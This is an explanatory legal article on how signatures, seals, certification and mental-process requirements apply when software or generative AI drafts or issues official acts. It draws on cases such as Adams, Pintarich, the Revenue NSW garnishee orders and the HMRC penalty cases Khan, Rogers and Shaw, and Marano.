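# Signatures, Certification and Legal Validity When AI Systems Draft or Issue Official Acts

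## What a signature, seal or certificate does in an official act

An official act is a document or decision with legal effect that a public authority or court issues, or that someone formally submits to one. Tax assessments, court judgments and briefs filed by lawyers are all official acts. An administrative decision is an authority's binding ruling on one person's case, such as a refusal of a benefit. Signatures, seals and certificates show that an official act is genuine and that someone with authority made it. They also help settle who must answer for it if it is wrong.

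Signatures, seals and certificates came into use when people read the files and wrote the letters. Software now does part of that work. Some programs apply fixed rules and print the result, and newer ones compose the text themselves. How well a signature works on a letter that no person wrote depends on the signature's original purpose.

### Why law insists on form

Much of the modern discussion goes back to "Consideration and Form" (1941), an article about private contracts by the American legal scholar Lon Fuller. Common-law courts generally refuse to enforce a promise without consideration, which is something given in exchange for it. Fuller noticed that some objections to enforcing such a promise have nothing to do with its content. The proof may be unreliable, or the promisor may have spoken on impulse. A ceremony such as sealing the document removes these objections (see the extract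 in Open Casebook's *Formalism in Our Law of Contracts*). It does not remove the separate objection that gifts matter too little to take up a court's time.

Fuller derived the functions of form from this. *From the Will Theory to the Principle of Private Autonomy* (2000), by the Harvard law professor Duncan Kennedy, lists three. Form supplies good evidence of what people agreed, makes them think before they commit themselves, and draws a clear line between promises that bind in law and those that don't, so that people can plan around it. Fuller called this last function channelling. A casebook chapter, CALI's *Bargain or Gift?*, counts four functions because it separates deterrence from caution. Kennedy adds that the penalty for skipping a required form is nullity, however plain the person's intentions were.

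A formality can also survive after it stops serving its purpose. Sealing a document once required hot wax and an object that represented its owner, a process that made people pause and left proof. In a passage reprinted by CALI, the contracts scholar Melvin Eisenberg describes how the seal was gradually reduced to a printed word or the initials "L.S.", which few signers notice, let alone understand. About two-thirds of American states have passed statutes changing the rule that a seal makes a promise binding.

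Fuller had private parties in mind, and the functions shift somewhat when a public authority makes the act. The evidentiary function carries over directly, since a signed refusal proves that a refusal happened, and when. The cautionary function protects a different person. A private promisor pauses for their own protection, whereas an official who has to sign a detention order pauses to protect the person who will be detained. The channelling function separates a draft from a final act, which matters a great deal in practice because time limits for appeal usually run from the final act. The recipient of a public act also needs to know two things that hardly matter in a contract between neighbours: which authority issued it, since only some authorities have the power in question, and who will answer for it.

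### Signature, seal, certificate and internal approval

A signature is a mark, name or process that a person adopts to show that a document is theirs. The person need not write it by hand. In *Goodman v Eban (J) Ltd* (1954), two of the three judges in the English Court of Appeal accepted that a solicitor's bill of costs was signed when it bore a rubber-stamped copy of a signature. Sir Raymond Evershed, in the majority, said that someone must put their name on the document "so as to personally authenticate" it. The third judge, Lord Justice Denning, thought that people sign only by writing with their own hand (Landmark Chambers, *No more waiting for the ink to dry*, 2019).

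Evershed's view has held up better than Denning's. *The Signature in Law*, a treatise, includes seal imprints, fingerprints, printed names and rubber stamps among the marks that people have used as signatures. Penningtons' *A case to digest* describes a 2015 case in which an agent used a signature machine to put the chef Gordon Ramsay's name on a guarantee to a landlord. The guarantee still bound Ramsay. The US Justice Department's *Whether the President May Sign a Bill...* (2005) similarly advises that the President may have a subordinate apply the signature to a bill, for example by autopen, a machine that reproduces handwriting. But the advice assumes that the President has already decided to approve the bill, and it doesn't transfer that decision to the subordinate.

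A seal or office stamp, including an electronic seal, ties a document to an organisation rather than a person. It identifies the department but does not show which of its staff, if any, looked at the case.

Certification is a signed statement that something is true or that the signer has checked it. A signer might certify, for example, that a copy matches the original or that every case cited in a brief exists. A certificate can be false even if the signature on it is genuine, and the signer is then responsible for the false statement.

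Internal approval is the step in which an authorised person adopts a draft as the authority's decision, before any copy goes out. The recipient does not see this step, and the only record of it may be initials on a file or an entry in a log. The letter that follows may bear someone else's name.

### Acting in a minister's name

Statutes often give a power to a minister, but the letter that exercises it comes from a civil servant. English law justifies this through *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943). Lord Kerr retold the facts in the UK Supreme Court's *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020). Wartime regulations allowed the Commissioners of Works to requisition property. The First Commissioner was a minister, but an assistant secretary in the ministry decided to requisition a factory. The challengers argued that a commissioner should have decided in person, and they lost. Lord Greene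 said that ministers' functions were "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them".

The official's decision is therefore the minister's decision, and the minister answers for it in Parliament. If an important matter went to someone too junior to handle it, the minister also answers for that choice of official.

In *R v Secretary of State for Justice* (2015), usually known as *Bourgass*, the UK Supreme Court explained that this is neither private-law agency nor, strictly, delegation, because a delegate normally acts in their own name. The court also said that Parliament can exclude the principle, expressly or by implication, that the minister's choice of officials must be rational and fair, and that the principle does not cover people who hold an independent office under statute. This last limit decided the point in *Bourgass*. Prison rules required the Secretary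 of State's authority to keep a prisoner in segregation beyond 72 hours, and a policy document had let a senior prison officer give that authority by signing a form. Prison governors and their officers have their own powers under statute, so the court refused to treat them as the Secretary of State, and the officer's signature, though genuine, did not give the required authority.

The administrative lawyer Paul Daly notes in *Personal Ministerial Powers, Delegation and Soft Law* that the principle also holds in Australia and Canada, again unless a statute requires the minister to act personally. It is much less clear whether the principle covers software. Lord Greene was talking about "responsible officials", people of suitable seniority whom a minister had put in charge of the work. Illingworth, in *Medieval institutions*, expects difficulty once algorithms take decisions in a Secretary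 of State's name. Butler argues in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government* that the rules against delegation were meant to keep discretion, and with it political accountability, in the right hands, but that they had become permissive before algorithms arrived and may not suit them.

### Nullity, annulment and cure

A nullity is an act so defective that the law treats it as never having existed. Nobody has to obey it, at least in theory, and it does not become valid with time. Most defective acts, however, take effect and remain in force until a court annuls them, or sets them aside, and a person who misses the deadline for a challenge is usually bound by the result. Some defects can be cured. The authority may correct or reissue the act, or the legislature may pass a statute that validates it, sometimes retroactively. Countries draw these lines in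 different places, and courts do not always use the labels.

The case of Gerry Adams shows how serious the consequences can be. In July 1973 the British government interned Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, without trial in Northern Ireland. Article 4(1) of the governing order allowed detention where it appeared "to the Secretary of State" that a person was suspected of involvement in terrorism. Article 4(2) allowed a Secretary of State, a Minister of State or an Under Secretary to sign the resulting custody order. A Minister of State signed this one, and the case proceeded on the assumption that the Secretary of State, William Whitelaw, had never considered it. Adams twice tried to escape and in 1975 received sentences of 18 months and three years for the attempts. In 2009 he learned of a government lawyer's 1974 opinion, released under the 30-year rule, which concluded that a court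 would probably require the Secretary of State to have considered the matter personally.

The UK Supreme Court agreed with that opinion. The drafters had put making the order and signing it in separate paragraphs, and the judges took the separation as deliberate. They also gave weight to the gravity of detention without trial. The government could not argue that the workload was impossible, because Merlyn Rees, a later Secretary of State, had considered every such order personally. The order was invalid, even though article 4(2) entitled the person who signed it to do so, because the Secretary of State had not made the decision himself. The detention was therefore unlawful, there had been no lawful custody to escape from, and the court quashed the convictions 45 years after the trials. Lord Kerr called the order "invalid" rather than a "nullity", but the effect was much the same.

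David Lock (2020) warned in *The Gerry Adams judgment*, on the day of the ruling, that it might lead people to challenge a significant number of officials' decisions as having no legal effect. Parliament tried to validate the old custody orders retrospectively through section 46 of the *Northern Ireland Troubles (Legacy and Reconciliation) Act 2023*. The next government included the repeal of that section in its draft of *The Northern Ireland Troubles (Legacy and Reconciliation) Act 2023 (Remedial) Order 2025* and proposed replacement clauses. The Northern Ireland Secretary, Hilary Benn (2025), explained in *The Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* that these would treat an order by a junior minister as always having been the Secretary of State's own. One effect is that Adams and others in the same position would get no compensation. Supporters were still arguing for the Bill in a debate on 19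 May 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Benn described the defect as the lack of Whitelaw's personal signature on the order. That is not quite what the judges found, since article 4(2) never required his signature. Benn's stronger point is that the decision would have been the same on the same papers. That may be true, but if the purpose of requiring a senior person to decide is caution, an assurance decades later about what that person would have done is a poor substitute for careful consideration at the time.

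### Four questions, and two kinds of software

The *Adams* litigation turned on matters that arise for any official act, whether or not a computer had a part in it:

1. Who decided? This may be a named person, an office, or nobody in particular.
2. How does the document show it? A signature, a seal, a certificate and a line of small print each show something different.
3. Who answers for errors? It may be the signer, the minister or the authority as a body.
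4. What follows if the formality is missing? The act may be a nullity, or open to annulment, or curable, or entirely unharmed.

The answers depend heavily on the kind of software. Rule-based automation applies rules that people wrote, so the same input always gives the same output. Generative AI composes text without a written rule that determines the output in advance. Even a model set up to give the same output for the same input is not following a rule that an official drafted and could point to.

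*AI and Public Law*, a 2025 lecture by the UK Supreme Court judge Lord Sales, makes a similar but slightly different distinction. It uses "automated decision-making" broadly, to include even a computerised decision tree, and "AI" for systems that adapt themselves and can give answers their programmers did not foresee. AI in this sense includes generative AI and models that learn from data to score or rank people, which may produce no text. Sales warns that it can be hard to find out how or why such systems reached a decision, which is hard to reconcile with any duty to give reasons.

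### One refusal letter, produced four ways

Suppose Anna Hale asks a government department for help with her rent. The law sets a savings limit of £16,000. She receives a letter refusing her claim on the ground that she has £16,400 in savings. She actually has £14,600; a person or a system swapped two digits. The letter has the same wording in each version of the example below.

Daniel Price, a caseworker, reads the file, decides, and signs the letter. Hale can infer that an identifiable person adopted the letter as his own, and she knows whom to ask about the figure. If the power belongs to a minister, Price's decision counts as the minister's under *Carltona*. Hale can reasonably guess that Price saw her bank statement, though his signature doesn't certify that he did.

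**An office stamps it in bulk.** A clerk prints 300 refusals on a Friday and stamps each with the head of office's signature. Under Evershed's test, the stamp can count as signing if the head of office has adopted it for that use. Hale can infer that the office stands behind the letter and that it is no longer a draft, but not that the head of office has heard of her. Price may have approved her refusal on its own merits that Tuesday, or the head of office may have approved all 300 together. Only the internal record would show which, and Hale doesn't receive it with the letter.

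When rule-based software issues the refusal, a program compares the savings entry with the limit and prints the letter, with a line at the foot explaining that it needs no signature. No person considers the case, so the decision is fully automated. In one respect Hale learns more from this letter than from one signed by Price. The stated reason is the actual reason, anyone with £16,400 on file would get the same answer, and she can redo the comparison herself. If the refusal is wrong, the error must be in the entry or the rule. She can't assume that anyone considered an exception, for instance for money set aside for a funeral, unless the rules provide for one. She also can't tell from the foot of the letter who made the decision. The candidates include the officials who approved the rules and the department as a whole.

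**Generative AI drafts the letter and an official approves it.** A model reads the file and writes the letter. Price sees the draft on a screen and clicks "approve", and the system adds his name. The result can be identical to the letter that Price wrote and signed himself. Hale can infer that someone using Price's account released it, and the log may give the time and possibly how long the draft was open. She can't tell whether Price opened the bank statement, or whether the model copied £16,400 from the file or generated it without a source. The paragraph of reasons is a further difficulty. Sales observes that courts resist justifications that an authority constructs after the event. Here the model may have written the reasons before Price had formed any view, and he may have adopted them although they were not his own.

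The distinction in *Adams* between making an order and signing it applies to the click. Price may have weighed the draft against the file and made the decision at 10:42, or he may have signed a refusal that no one with the power to refuse had yet considered.

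## A tax letter that was held not to be a decision in Australia

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered an act close to Price's click. An officer of the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) typed some figures into software, which assembled a letter from a template. On a natural reading, the letter cancelled more than 300,000 Australian dollars of interest on a tax debt. The taxpayer borrowed money and paid the sum in the letter. The appeal judges held, by two to one, that nobody at the ATO had decided to cancel the interest, so he still owed most of it.

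### How the letter came to be sent

Joseph Pintarich filed his tax returns for 2010 to 2013 late. In November 2014 the ATO put his debt at $1,156,787.72, of which about $821,000 was tax and $335,000 was general interest charge, the interest that builds up on unpaid tax. His accountant asked the ATO to remit (cancel) the interest. Section 8AAG of the Taxation Administration Act 1953 gives the Commissioner of Taxation that power, but in cases of late payment the Commissioner may use it only when "satisfied" of certain things, for instance that special circumstances make remission fair. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart who could exercise the power in a Deputy Commissioner's name.

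Celantano and Pintarich spoke by phone on 4 or 5 December but had different understandings of what they had agreed. Celantano wrote in a note at the time that the ATO wanted the tax in full "whilst we consider the remission" of the interest. Pintarich remembered Celantano telling him that if he paid by February "it will all be over and done with". He asked for that in writing so he could take it to his bank.

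Celantano logged a payment of $821,762.75, which was the tax alone, and entered some details into what he called a "template bulk issue letter". The letter, sent on 8 December, said the ATO would accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that was "inclusive of an estimated general interest charge". It ended with a Deputy Commissioner's name but no signature, which made no legal difference because of a provision in the tax regulations. Celantano had not read the letter before it was sent, and at the trial he could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into it. Woellner (2020), in *‘It is a bad look’*, attributes the lack of a final check to limitations in the ATO's system.

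The bank lent Pintarich the money because of the letter, and he paid on 30 January. By then the ATO had sent him three statements of account showing that interest was still growing. When his accountant asked about the request in February, Celantano replied that he was still reviewing it. The ATO refused it in May 2015 and demanded $344,604.90 within 14 days. In August a different Deputy Commissioner wrote that the December letter "was issued in error" and put the debt at $361,222.47. In May 2016 the ATO remitted a small part of the interest, partly because its letter had led Pintarich to borrow.

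### The majority's two-part test

Pintarich argued that the ATO had already used its power in December 2014 and could not use it again in 2016. Both sides accepted that he would win if the letter recorded a decision to remit. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2017), the trial judge, Justice Tracey, held that the letter recorded no such decision. He read the $839,115.43 as the tax plus the interest that would accrue between the letter and the end of January.

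On appeal, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington thought Pintarich's reading was the more natural one, but he still lost. They held that a decision to remit requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. They took this from *Semunigus*, an earlier case in which a refugee tribunal member had signed a decision and a further submission arrived later the same day. The dispute there was about whether signing had made the member's conclusion final, and nobody doubted that he had made up his mind.

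In Pintarich's case there was an outward expression of a decision but no conclusion behind it. Celantano was the only person considering the request, and he had not weighed the reasons for it or applied section 8AAG. He mistakenly believed that he lacked the authority to grant it. An internal policy limited officers of his rank to $75,000, but his legal authority had no limit. He had reached a conclusion about giving Pintarich time to pay, but the judges treated that as a separate matter.

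There is a good argument for this result. Parliament gave the power to someone who must be satisfied that remission is justified. If the letter were enough by itself, a badly worded template could cancel a debt that no one with the power had considered. The reasoning resembles that in the *Adams* case, where a properly signed order could not replace a decision that the Secretary of State had not made. The evidence was also unusually clear, since Celantano wrote his notes and logged the sum before any dispute arose.

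The majority did not claim that the test fits every question. They left standing a Western Australian ruling about two organisations that wanted to hold polo tournaments on the same beach on the same day. The court in that case held that by granting one permit the shire had also refused the other, even if no official had considered refusing it.

They accepted that people might see the result as unfair and that it could make official letters less reliable. But they considered the circumstances unusual, and said an agency would normally need evidence to persuade a court that a letter did not reflect a real conclusion. The agency holds that evidence, however, and a taxpayer who receives a letter cannot see the officer's notes or find out what the officer was thinking.

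### Justice Kerr's dissent

Justice Kerr agreed with the majority about what the letter meant, but not that a general description of how people usually make decisions could settle whether the ATO had made this one. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. Celantano was working on a request that the ATO had allocated to him, and he had full authority to grant it. Nothing in the letter would have warned Pintarich that it was a mistake.

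In Kerr's view, the letter was no different from one that an officer dictates, a typist gets wrong, and the officer signs without checking. He also pointed out that a court order takes effect even if its words are not what the judge intended, and that courts have separate procedures for correcting it. He accepted that some documents have no effect at all, such as a tax demand from a dog catcher.

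Kerr was most troubled that an official could disown a decision by testifying to a private intention. The ATO was doing this selectively, standing by the part of the letter that gave Pintarich time to pay and disowning the part about interest. Kerr also raised the bank's position, although no party had done so and he did not rest his conclusion on it. The bank had lent money in reliance on an official assurance of the full debt, and the ruling might allow the ATO to put its own interests ahead of the lender's.

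His point about automation goes beyond the facts of the case. He wrote that the expectation that a person thinks before a decision issues "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". Agencies, he noted, already rely on software for bulk decisions, and people become involved only on review. If a decision requires a mental process, it is hard to see how a fully automated outcome could be one unless a statute makes it so. He wrote that "the legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static".

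One drawback of the dissent is that the public would pay for some mistakes that no one with authority had approved. Kerr also made Pintarich's claim to have relied innocently on the letter sound stronger than it was, since Pintarich received the three statements of account before he paid. But someone holding a letter with a "payout figure" could reasonably assume that routine statements had not yet been updated to reflect it.

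Kerr's approach would not have made every error permanent either. He noted that the ATO could have argued that the letter was a decision, but an invalid one because of Celantano's mistake. Australian law sometimes lets an authority treat such a decision as a nullity and make it again. The ATO chose not to make that argument, though it seems better than the majority's approach. The question would then have been whether the error was serious enough to undo an official act, which a recipient can at least contest by pointing to the document and the law, whereas the majority's approach depends on what was in an officer's mind.

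Neither opinion settled whether Pintarich's reliance on the letter could have bound the ATO on other grounds. During the appeal hearing, the judges asked whether he wanted to argue contract or estoppel, the rule that can stop someone going back on a representation that another person has acted on. He said he did, but all three judges refused permission because he had not raised these arguments at trial, where the ATO might have called different evidence. Kerr thought the arguments had some potential merit.

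### The High Court and the ATO's response

Pintarich then asked the High Court, Australia's highest court, for special leave to appeal. The High Court of Australia's *Results of Applications Listed for Determination* (2018) records that the court dismissed the application with costs on 17 October 2018. *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (Campbell, 2018) reports that the ground was insufficient prospects of success. A week after the dismissal, at a Senate hearing, a Deputy Commissioner agreed that the affair was "a bad look".

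The ATO set out its position in a Decision Impact Statement, which Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich* quotes at length. The ATO accepted that taxpayers should be able to rely on what it tells them, and replaced the unclear wording in the template. It also maintained that whether there was a decision depends on the objective facts as well as the document's terms. Sladen Legal objected that this leaves taxpayers to work out what the ATO has decided.

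According to the statement, the ATO had used this template 82,217 times in the year to October 2018. That figure doesn't show how many letters were wrong, but if one in a thousand misstated what the officer meant, this template alone would produce about 80 such letters a year. The majority had called such cases "unlikely to arise very often".

The ATO replied to Kerr that the case involved no "intelligent" decision-making system, because an individual officer was responsible for the decision. This is accurate, since the software only merged figures into fixed text. The fixed text also let the ATO correct the wording of every later letter with one change. An office that uses generative AI to write each letter afresh has no single sentence to correct, and an officer who doesn't read the draft knows even less about what it contains.

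Rewording the template did not fix the wider process. In a review of the same remission power, the Tax Ombudsman (2026) found inconsistent decisions, vague guidance and poor communication. The ATO agreed to all the Ombudsman's recommendations.

### Statutes that make the computer's output the official's decision

Parliament can avoid the question of mental process by legislating. Section 495A of the Migration Act 1958 allows the immigration minister to arrange for computer programs, under the minister's control, to make decisions and exercise powers under migration law. The Act then treats the minister as having made the program's decisions, even though the minister did not consider the cases. Lawyers call this rule of attribution "deeming". Britain uses a related device for tax notices, in section 103 of the Finance Act 2020.

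Section 495B adds a safeguard that Pintarich did not have. If the program was not functioning correctly, the minister may substitute a new decision, but only one more favourable to the applicant.

Provisions that expressly authorise computers to make decisions were already common when the High Court declined to hear Pintarich's appeal. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, cites a count of 29 such provisions across 11 federal agencies. Kerr's example was section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011, under which a program's decision is treated as the agency's.

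The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) sets out what is now the standard approach of the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts federal legislation. It advises departments that a system needs express legislative authority before it can make administrative decisions. The legislation must also nominate, by position or title, a natural person with ultimate responsibility for the decision, usually a minister or department head. If a body has its own legal personality, however, the legislation can nominate the body itself, which rather weakens the requirement for a natural person.

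Deeming works best where the law leaves nothing to judgement. If the only question is whether a fee was paid, treating the minister as having checked does little harm. Deeming is much harder to justify where the official must decide whether someone made reasonable efforts or is a fit and proper person. OPC tells departments to take advice from the Attorney-General's Department before automating such judgements, and warns that software may apply fixed criteria where each case should be decided on its merits.

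A bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, would go further by permitting software to exercise discretion and form a state of mind, according to Barlow in *Australian bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions amid robodebt concerns*. Parliament would then supply by statute the element that the judges found missing in Celantano.

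A deeming provision would probably not have helped Pintarich. These provisions cover decisions that a program makes under an authorised arrangement, and the ATO had not arranged for software to decide remissions. The program only produced a letter announcing a decision that no one had made. Deeming provisions would also not cover an AI system that an agency uses only to draft its correspondence.

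### Garnishee orders in New South Wales

The requirement of a mental process can also protect citizens against the state. A garnishee order directs a third party, typically a bank, to hand over a debtor's money. Under the Fines Act 1996, the state's Commissioner of Fines Administration may make one to collect an unpaid fine, but only if "satisfied" that the Act authorises enforcement. Revenue NSW, the state's debt collector, made 6,905 orders in 2010–11 and 1,517,748 in 2017–18, according to the NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW* (2024). Debtors received no specific notice beforehand, and some found out when they could not pay for groceries.

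From January 2016, software selected the debtors and sent the banks a file of thousands of names each night. No person approved the orders. The NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW case study* (2021) prints the opinion of lawyers the Ombudsman consulted, who concluded that this was unlawful because no authorised person had gone through the reasoning needed to be satisfied that an order could be made. Essentially the same reasoning defeated Pintarich, but here the missing mental process counted against the authority.

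Revenue NSW responded in March 2019 by having an officer check each batch before its release. The officer looked at a summary report on the whole batch, with a green or red light for each criterion, and released the file if every light was green. Because the software had already applied the same criteria when it chose the names, the lights should always have been green, and they almost always were. The lawyers accepted that one officer might validly decide many cases together, but not simply because a light was green.

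One of those lights also covered exclusions based on a machine-learning model rather than a written rule. Since September 2018 the model, trained on past refund decisions, had scored how likely each debtor was to be vulnerable, and the system excluded anyone who scored above 35%. The officer approving the batch could see that the exclusion had run, but not whether the model had misjudged a particular person. The Ombudsman did not investigate the model's design.

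The Ombudsman's final findings, in 2024, were that the fully automated system was contrary to law and that the version with the traffic lights, used until March 2022, was "wrong" in the statutory sense. Officers could make lawful decisions under the second version, but it neither gave them a clear basis for deciding nor properly recorded that they had decided. After further changes to the report, the state's Solicitor General advised that the version in use since May 2022 complied with the Fines Act. A debtor's letter might still sit unread on the file, so the Ombudsman recommended sending such cases to a person or flagging them for the officer. The NSW Government said that Revenue NSW would implement every recommendation.

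These findings did not cancel any order. To have an order cancelled, a debtor would have had to go to the Local Court or, in some circumstances, the Supreme Court, and the sum in dispute would probably have been less than a lawyer's fees.

### Federal reform in 2026

Australia has no general federal law on automated decisions. A royal commission recommended one in July 2023, after finding that Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering supposed overpayments from welfare recipients, was unlawful. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the government listed a framework for federal agencies' use of automated decision-making among its AI safety priorities,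 with the Attorney-General in charge.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a private member's bill on 7 September 2026. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) lists the bill's main features as mandatory transparency, human oversight and rights of review. A machine-written summary on the bill-tracking site OPAX adds that it would generally bar automating discretionary judgements, with exceptions, which is close to the opposite of the disability insurance bill. The government is unlikely to support Chaney's bill because it is still consulting on its own safeguards, according to her *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

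In October 2026 the employment department confirmed that some of the harshest automated welfare penalties would resume, more than two years after it began suspending them over IT errors and failures to implement policy. The department promised IT changes and better training, but advocates said it had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions (Brookes, 2026, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*).

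A narrower duty takes effect on 10 December 2026. According to a Mondaq article on government transparency, agencies and other organisations under federal privacy law will have to state in their privacy policies whether they use software to make, or largely determine, decisions with serious effects on individuals. The disclosure covers types of decision, so a person who reads the policy still won't learn whether anyone considered their case.

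## Tax penalties issued by computer in Britain and the United States

The Australian tax office was not bound by its letter to Pintarich because no official had made a decision. In Britain, taxpayers used a similar argument against the tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs (HMRC). HMRC had for years used computers to issue penalties for late tax returns, under statutes that assigned some of the steps to "an officer". The taxpayers argued that they owed nothing if no officer had taken those steps. Several won before Parliament changed the law retrospectively. In the United States, Congress has required since 1998 that a supervisor approve a penalty in writing, unless a computer calculated it.

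### The "flesh and blood" officer

Khan Properties Ltd filed a company tax return about six weeks late and received a penalty. Section 100 of the Taxes Management Act 1970 allows "an officer of the Board" (the Board being the commissioners who run HMRC) to impose such a penalty at the amount that "in his opinion, is correct or appropriate". According to Taxation's *Computer is not a person* (2017), the notice came from "HMRC CT Services" and named no person, although it included the phrase "I attach".

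The company appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, where most British tax disputes start. In *Khan Properties v HMRC* (2017), Judge Richard Thomas held that section 100 requires a "flesh and blood human being who is an officer of HMRC". According to a summary on the tax website Ross Martin, this officer must decide on the penalty but may then leave a computer to carry out the instructions. The judge also thought that the notice should name the officer, because the taxpayer has to address an appeal to that person. He found no officer's name on it. HMRC had supplied a manual extract showing that its system issued these penalties automatically. The company would have won in any case, since the judge accepted that it had a reasonable excuse for filing late.

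In the earlier case of *Donaldson* (2016), the Court of Appeal accepted that HMRC could decide, as a general policy, to penalise everyone whose return was more than three months late. According to Mazars' *Company tax return late filing penalty must be issued by an individual*, the judges doubted whether a computer that sent notices under the policy would meet the separate duty to notify the taxpayer, but they did not have to decide. HMRC also seems to have known that section 100 was a weak point. In *An officer and an automaton*, the barrister Keith Gordon (2020) called *Khan* HMRC's first public defeat on automation and added that HMRC had dropped the penalties before a hearing in several of his own earlier cases.

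In *Expion Silverstone Ltd v Revenue & Customs* (2018), Judge Nigel Popplewell of the First-tier Tribunal directed HMRC to name the officer who had decided to penalise a company for three late returns about agency workers, and to explain how and when the officer had decided. HMRC had charged £250, £500 and £1,000, and its only evidence of a decision was a one-page printout listing the charges. It asked for more time because the question "goes to the heart of how penalties are issued", then admitted that its computer systems had issued the penalties automatically and that it could not name anyone. Popplewell allowed the appeal. He also quoted HMRC's argument in *Donaldson* that section 100 penalties, unlike those in dispute there, needed an authorised officer's decision.

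The law allowed an initial penalty of up to £3,000 for a late return of this kind. The penalties of £250, £500 and £1,000 came from a fixed scale based on the number of offences in 12 months. Someone had probably used judgement in setting that scale, but HMRC could not show that anyone had formed an opinion about Expion.

### An officer's authority is enough

Judge Thomas had deliberately limited *Khan* so that it did not apply to penalties for late personal tax returns, which come under Schedule 55 to the Finance Act 2009. Schedule 55 sets a £100 penalty for missing the deadline, daily penalties of £10 after three months (up to £900), and at six months the greater of £300 and 5% of the tax that the return would have shown. It mostly refers to "HMRC" and not to an officer. But a taxpayer can only be late if HMRC has first told them to file, and section 8 of the 1970 Act requires a notice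 "given to him by an officer of the Board". A penalty could therefore still fail if no officer had given that notice.

In 2018 the First-tier Tribunal cancelled the penalties of two taxpayers, Nigel Rogers and Craig Shaw, on the ground that a person must issue them. It expected a named officer to sign the notice, or at least to be identifiable as the person giving it, and it remarked that HMRC's standard notice used "we" where a person would have written "I". Neither man had raised the point about the notice, though Rogers had emailed to mention a recent ruling that penalties must come from humans.

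HMRC appealed and won in the Upper Tribunal's *Rogers and Shaw* decision (2019). The judges held that section 8 requires someone with the status of an officer to authorise the notice, but does not require HMRC to identify that officer. A demand for a tax return from a police constable would have no legal force, but one from HMRC could be valid without a signature or an officer's name.

HMRC then had to prove that officers had authorised these two notices, and four officers described the process. An HMRC team writes and updates the criteria for who must file a return. Computers scan the database for people who meet them. A small team checks 200 of the selected cases by hand to confirm they meet the criteria. HMRC sends the digital notices itself, and a contractor called Communisis posts the paper ones. The judges thought this was sufficient because officers had decided the criteria and the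 law did not require them "personally to place stamped letters in post-boxes".

This is a sensible way to find a human decision behind rule-based automation. If a written rule fully determines who gets a notice, the people who adopted the rule have in effect approved every notice it produces. The 200 checks confirm that the software follows the rule. The reasoning would apply much less well to a model that had learned from past data whom to select, because no officer would have written its criteria.

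### Marano and the microfiche

Peter Marano's case involved far more money. HMRC's records showed that it had sent a notice to file to his home on 6 April 2013. He missed the deadline of 31 January 2014, and HMRC charged the first penalty, £100, the next month. He filed a return in 2017, and HMRC used it to assess tax of £5,744,219. It then charged two more penalties for filing six and twelve months late, each 5% of that sum and together £574,422. Marano had paid the tax voluntarily during the 2012–13 tax year, before it was due, and his accountants had told HMRC about the capital gain that produced it.

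Marano appealed and required HMRC to prove that an officer had been involved. HMRC produced a microfiche of computer output showing the date, Marano's name and address, and his taxpayer reference number. It also produced the entry in its self-assessment system recording that a return had gone out, and similar records for the penalties. Its witness described the two large penalties as "raised automatically in self-assessment" and did not explain what any officer had done.

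In April 2020 the First-tier Tribunal found for HMRC, concluding that HMRC staff must have designed and authorised the programs. It reasoned that somebody must have programmed the system, that nothing suggested anyone had hacked it, and that the penalties matched the statute. It did not think it "reasonable or credible" that in 2013 HMRC's computers were under the control of "some sort of artificial intelligence, capable of deciding its own parameters".

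The Upper Tribunal rejected this inference as speculation in *Marano v Revenue and Customs Commissioners* (2023). The microfiche was evidence that something had gone out, but not of how anyone had decided to send it. The judges could think of other explanations that did not involve hackers or AI, such as a consultant building the penalty program without any authority to choose the criteria, or HMRC outsourcing the whole system. HMRC could not rely on the fuller evidence from *Rogers and Shaw* either, because a tribunal has to decide each appeal on the evidence in front of it.

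I think the Upper Tribunal was right about this and that its approach will hold up better over time than the First-tier Tribunal's. The First-tier Tribunal could dismiss the idea of an AI choosing its own criteria because it was considering a system from 2013. A tribunal considering a 2026 system could not dismiss it so easily, and would need someone to explain how the software worked.

The Upper Tribunal would have allowed Marano's appeal on this point under the law as it stood when the First-tier Tribunal ruled, but the law had since changed.

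### Section 103

The government announced the change on 31 October 2019, a few weeks before the Upper Tribunal heard *Rogers and Shaw*, and it became law in July 2020 as section 103 of the *Finance Act 2020*. HMRC may now do anything that tax legislation allows an officer to do, with or without a computer, and with the same effect as if an officer had done it, or an officer of a particular kind where the law specifies one. The section is a validating statute, and courts must treat it as always having been in force, except for taxpayers who had already won on this ground before 11 March 2020 and whose victory still stood on that date. Khan Properties and Expion could therefore keep their wins, but a taxpayer still waiting for an appeal against an identical notice could not use the argument.

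Gordon, who represented Marano, argued that section 103 did much less. Tax law defines HMRC as its commissioners and officers together. On his reading, the section let those people use computers for administrative work, but one of them still had to authorise the notice, and HMRC had to prove that this had happened.

In *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024), the Court of Appeal rejected that reading, as the Upper Tribunal had. Lady Justice Asplin, with whom the other two judges agreed, pointed out that it would make the section nearly circular, since the section would say only that an officer or commissioner could do anything an officer could do. She concluded that "HMRC" had to mean the department as a body. The exception for people who had already won supported her view, since Parliament would not have needed it if HMRC still had to prove an officer's involvement. HMRC now only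 has to show that the notice came from HMRC, which Marano did not dispute.

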